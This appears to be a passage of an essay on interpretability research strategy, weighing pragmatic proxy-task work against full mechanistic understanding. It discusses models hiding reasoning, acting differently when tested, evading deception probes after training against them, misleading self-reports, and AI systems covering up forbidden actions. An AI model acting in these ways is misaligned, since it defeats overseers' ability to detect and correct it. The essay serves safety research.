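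This approach works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, investigators will have to get more evidence from activations.

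### New inputs and claims of absence

Understanding should help most with predicting what a model will do on new kinds of input. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an overview of work on circuits, lists this first among the expected benefits. The DeepMind team tested a version of this idea. They expected a classifier built from a few readable SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. This result is stronger evidence against SAE features than against the value of understanding, because a feature's label often fits only some of the text that activates it. People who could state the algorithm, as with GPT-2's name movers and the sparse model's bracket counting, did predict mistakes on new inputs.

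Showing that a model will never do something is harder still. Barez and colleagues count this among the jobs that call for mechanistic analysis, because tests of behaviour can confirm only that a capability is present. If a model passes n independent tests without a single failure, one can say with 95% confidence that

failure rate < 3 / n (approximately)

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to a million failures in a billion conversations. The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which is false if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The same limit applies to a handle that has suppressed a behaviour in 3,000 trials. An explanation could give a reason to expect the same result on untested inputs, but only if it covered every route to the behaviour. A researcher could easily miss one, as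 GPT-2's backup name movers show.

### Why two teams changed course

In December 2025, the DeepMind team said they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now choose problems that they think matter for making advanced AI go well. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which use today's models and have an objective result. In one, researchers have to discover a goal that someone else has secretly trained into a model. The team start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and use complicated ones only when those fail.

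Much of their argument comes from their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They judged SAEs by how closely the SAEs reproduced a model's activations using few features. The SAEs improved on this measure, but nobody could say what a given improvement would let people do. The team learned more from trying SAEs on actual tasks. SAEs were good at finding things no one had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, simpler methods worked better. The team also doubt that full reverse engineering is possible, partly because networks compensate for ablations and SAEs still leave large errors.

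Rob Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, summarises the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety methods to fill the gaps. The team do not want everyone to abandon the ambitious programme, but they think an additional researcher would usually do more good on proxy tasks, and that researchers doing ambitious work should also have to demonstrate its value on tasks. A reader commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that people can rarely predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

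Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

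An experiment by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also supervised by the DeepMind team, illustrates a description above the level of circuits. They compared a reasoning model, which works through problems at length before answering, with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. Once given the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. Venhoff and Arcuschin suspected that training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack, not how. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it into backtracking, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Their account doesn't identify which attention heads are involved, but it is easy to remember and to use in planning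 another experiment.

Some of Lindsey's reasons for the change increase the need for explanations. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in the situation led to its decision, and they have to explain the causes to the public. An opaque mechanism can't help them give that explanation, however good the causal evidence is.

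### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025) defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares studying a model's behaviour to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger lets programmers watch the program run, and they often discover that they had made several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for instance that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be.

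Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would defeat it. This matters because future models will probably differ a lot from present ones. By comparison, people who fix a program by toggling settings until it works cannot tell when it will break again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that people struggle to predict harmful behaviour, and therefore to rule it out, because they do not understand the mechanisms inside models.

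Gao cites as evidence of progress that about six channels and neurons can explain a behaviour in a sparse model, while the 2022 IOI circuit needed over two dozen heads of 64 channels each to explain a behaviour of similar complexity. Gao concedes that the comparison is loose, because researchers trained the sparse models to be readable. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. For Gao, this leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it is also a sign that full understanding is far off.

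*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a more optimistic view of ordinary networks. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence because flaws in the architecture of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, had made its later layers messy, and weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

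Even if the estimate is right, readable neurons do not guarantee a readable mechanism, as Llama's arithmetic shows. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks Goodfire for a harder test, which is whether its explanations predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than reading the prompt does. The suggested cases include gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

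Others doubt that the goal is attainable. A commenter on Gao's post argues that models contain too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question does not solve this, because one would still have to show that nothing else in the model overturns the answer. And if good but imperfect arguments are enough for the ambitious programme, the commenter sees little difference between it and the pragmatic one. That seems a fair description of much of the dispute, which is mostly about how to divide the effort. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed in November 2026 whether understanding models makes them safer, also do not favour either approach. In their view, mechanistic analysis supports the strongest claims about how a model works, but it is resource-intensive and often incomplete, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

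### Handles that fail without warning

The most serious problem with relying on a handle is that it may stop working without anyone noticing. The DeepMind team give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It could pass every benchmark made of such cases and still miss a model that deceives strategically, giving the same negative result as it would for an honest model.

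Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains how this can happen with a probe for the concept of a cat. Researchers build the probe from examples, which cannot cover every context. At worst, the model represents cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as metaphors along different directions, and the probe detects only one of them. This is unlikely for cats but more likely for something like ethical reasoning.

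The failure would be hard to spot. Suppose a probe catches 99% of the familiar kind of deception and 5% of a new kind. If a new model's deception is split evenly between the two, the probe catches 52% of it. The developers see fewer alarms than they expected and may conclude that the model has become more honest.

Developers can make this worse by acting on the alarms. If they train a model to avoid setting off a probe, they may reward it for representing the same thing in a way the probe cannot read. Choosing between finished models by their alarm rates creates weaker pressure in the same direction. Another commenter on Gao's post thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can ever be, and hopes that deeper understanding would let developers correct the underlying problem instead.

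Proxy tasks have a similar weakness, because researchers may get better at the task without getting closer to its purpose. The DeepMind team acknowledge this and advise researchers to keep looking for ways in which progress on the task could fail to serve that purpose. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the team's change of course, still considers this a risk throughout the approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a team that pursues both understanding and a measurable result will end up pursuing only the result.

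### Anaesthetics, aspirin and thalidomide

One reply is that people safely rely on many things they do not understand. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still disagree about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces inflammation. Masons built cathedrals long before anyone could calculate the forces in an arch.

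The comparison with anaesthesia works well when people use a causal finding on the model they tested it on, with similar inputs, and can see the results. An anaesthetist watches the patient throughout the operation and can act at the first sign of waking, but people who use a causal finding to detect a model's lies get no such sign when they miss one.

Human bodies also hardly change from one decade to the next, so evidence from old trials still applies. Developers replace their models every few months, and a steering direction from one model generally doesn't carry over to another with different weights. Researchers can find a new direction, but they need new tests each time, and a more capable model may be better at recognising them. Patients' bodies also don't adapt to defeat an anaesthetic, whereas a model trained against a probe can change in ways that evade it. Antibiotics are a closer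 comparison, because they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

Medicine has also had silent failures. In the late 1950s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness because it seemed remarkably safe in adults. Thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs before manufacturers withdrew it. The evidence about adults did not apply to embryos. Knowing a drug's mechanism can help researchers anticipate this kind of harm. Vane's discovery also explained why aspirin irritates the stomach. The drug blocks the production of substances that help protect the stomach lining.

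### Leaving the understanding to AI systems

If no person can follow a circuit of 4,000 connections, perhaps an AI system could. Today's automated explainers make too many mistakes for this, but they may improve. Someone who merely trusts an AI system's assurance that it has found the explanation of φ falls short even of knowing why φ happens. In Wei's notation, they know only this:

K(there is a t such that t : φ)

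This person knows that an explanation exists but not what it is. If the system adds a short, true summary, the person is like the child who has heard that faulty wiring caused the fire.

For steering and detection, it hardly matters whether people understand the mechanism, because they can test any method the system proposes. But they would have to take much of a claim that a model has no hidden aims on trust. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts could review a random 5% of the explanations without knowing which ones the software had flagged. They also suggest that auditors could plant misleading features to test whether the explainer gets them wrong.

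Random checks measure average quality much better than they catch rare errors. In a circuit with 4,000 descriptions, experts would review a random 200. If 40 of the 4,000 were wrong, there would be about a 13% chance that the sample included none of them. If only one were wrong, and it hid the dangerous behaviour, the experts would miss it 95% of the time. They also could not judge a description that relied on a concept no person has. They could instead ask the system to forecast the effects of ablations, but the system could get the right answers by running a copy of the model.

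An AI explainer's mistakes are also less independent than those of many human researchers, since one system may repeat the same error across every feature. Barez and colleagues warn that an AI explainer may favour explanations its users want to hear. If developers then use those explanations to improve the next explainer, the errors can reinforce themselves. People might prefer an older, weaker system that they have tested for longer. tsogt claims in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret larger ones, but this is far from established for mechanisms that people cannot follow.

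Asking a model to explain itself takes less work. Some models trained to disclose hidden objectives do so accurately. But a model can invent a plausible account of its own workings or deliberately mislead. Barez and colleagues hold that self-reports alone cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives.

Delegation is safest when the AI system returns something that a simple program can check, such as a formal proof. People would then have to trust only the checker and the statement it checked. They could be certain that a model never produces a given output on a defined set of inputs without knowing why. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues are of this type, but they cover only very small transformers.
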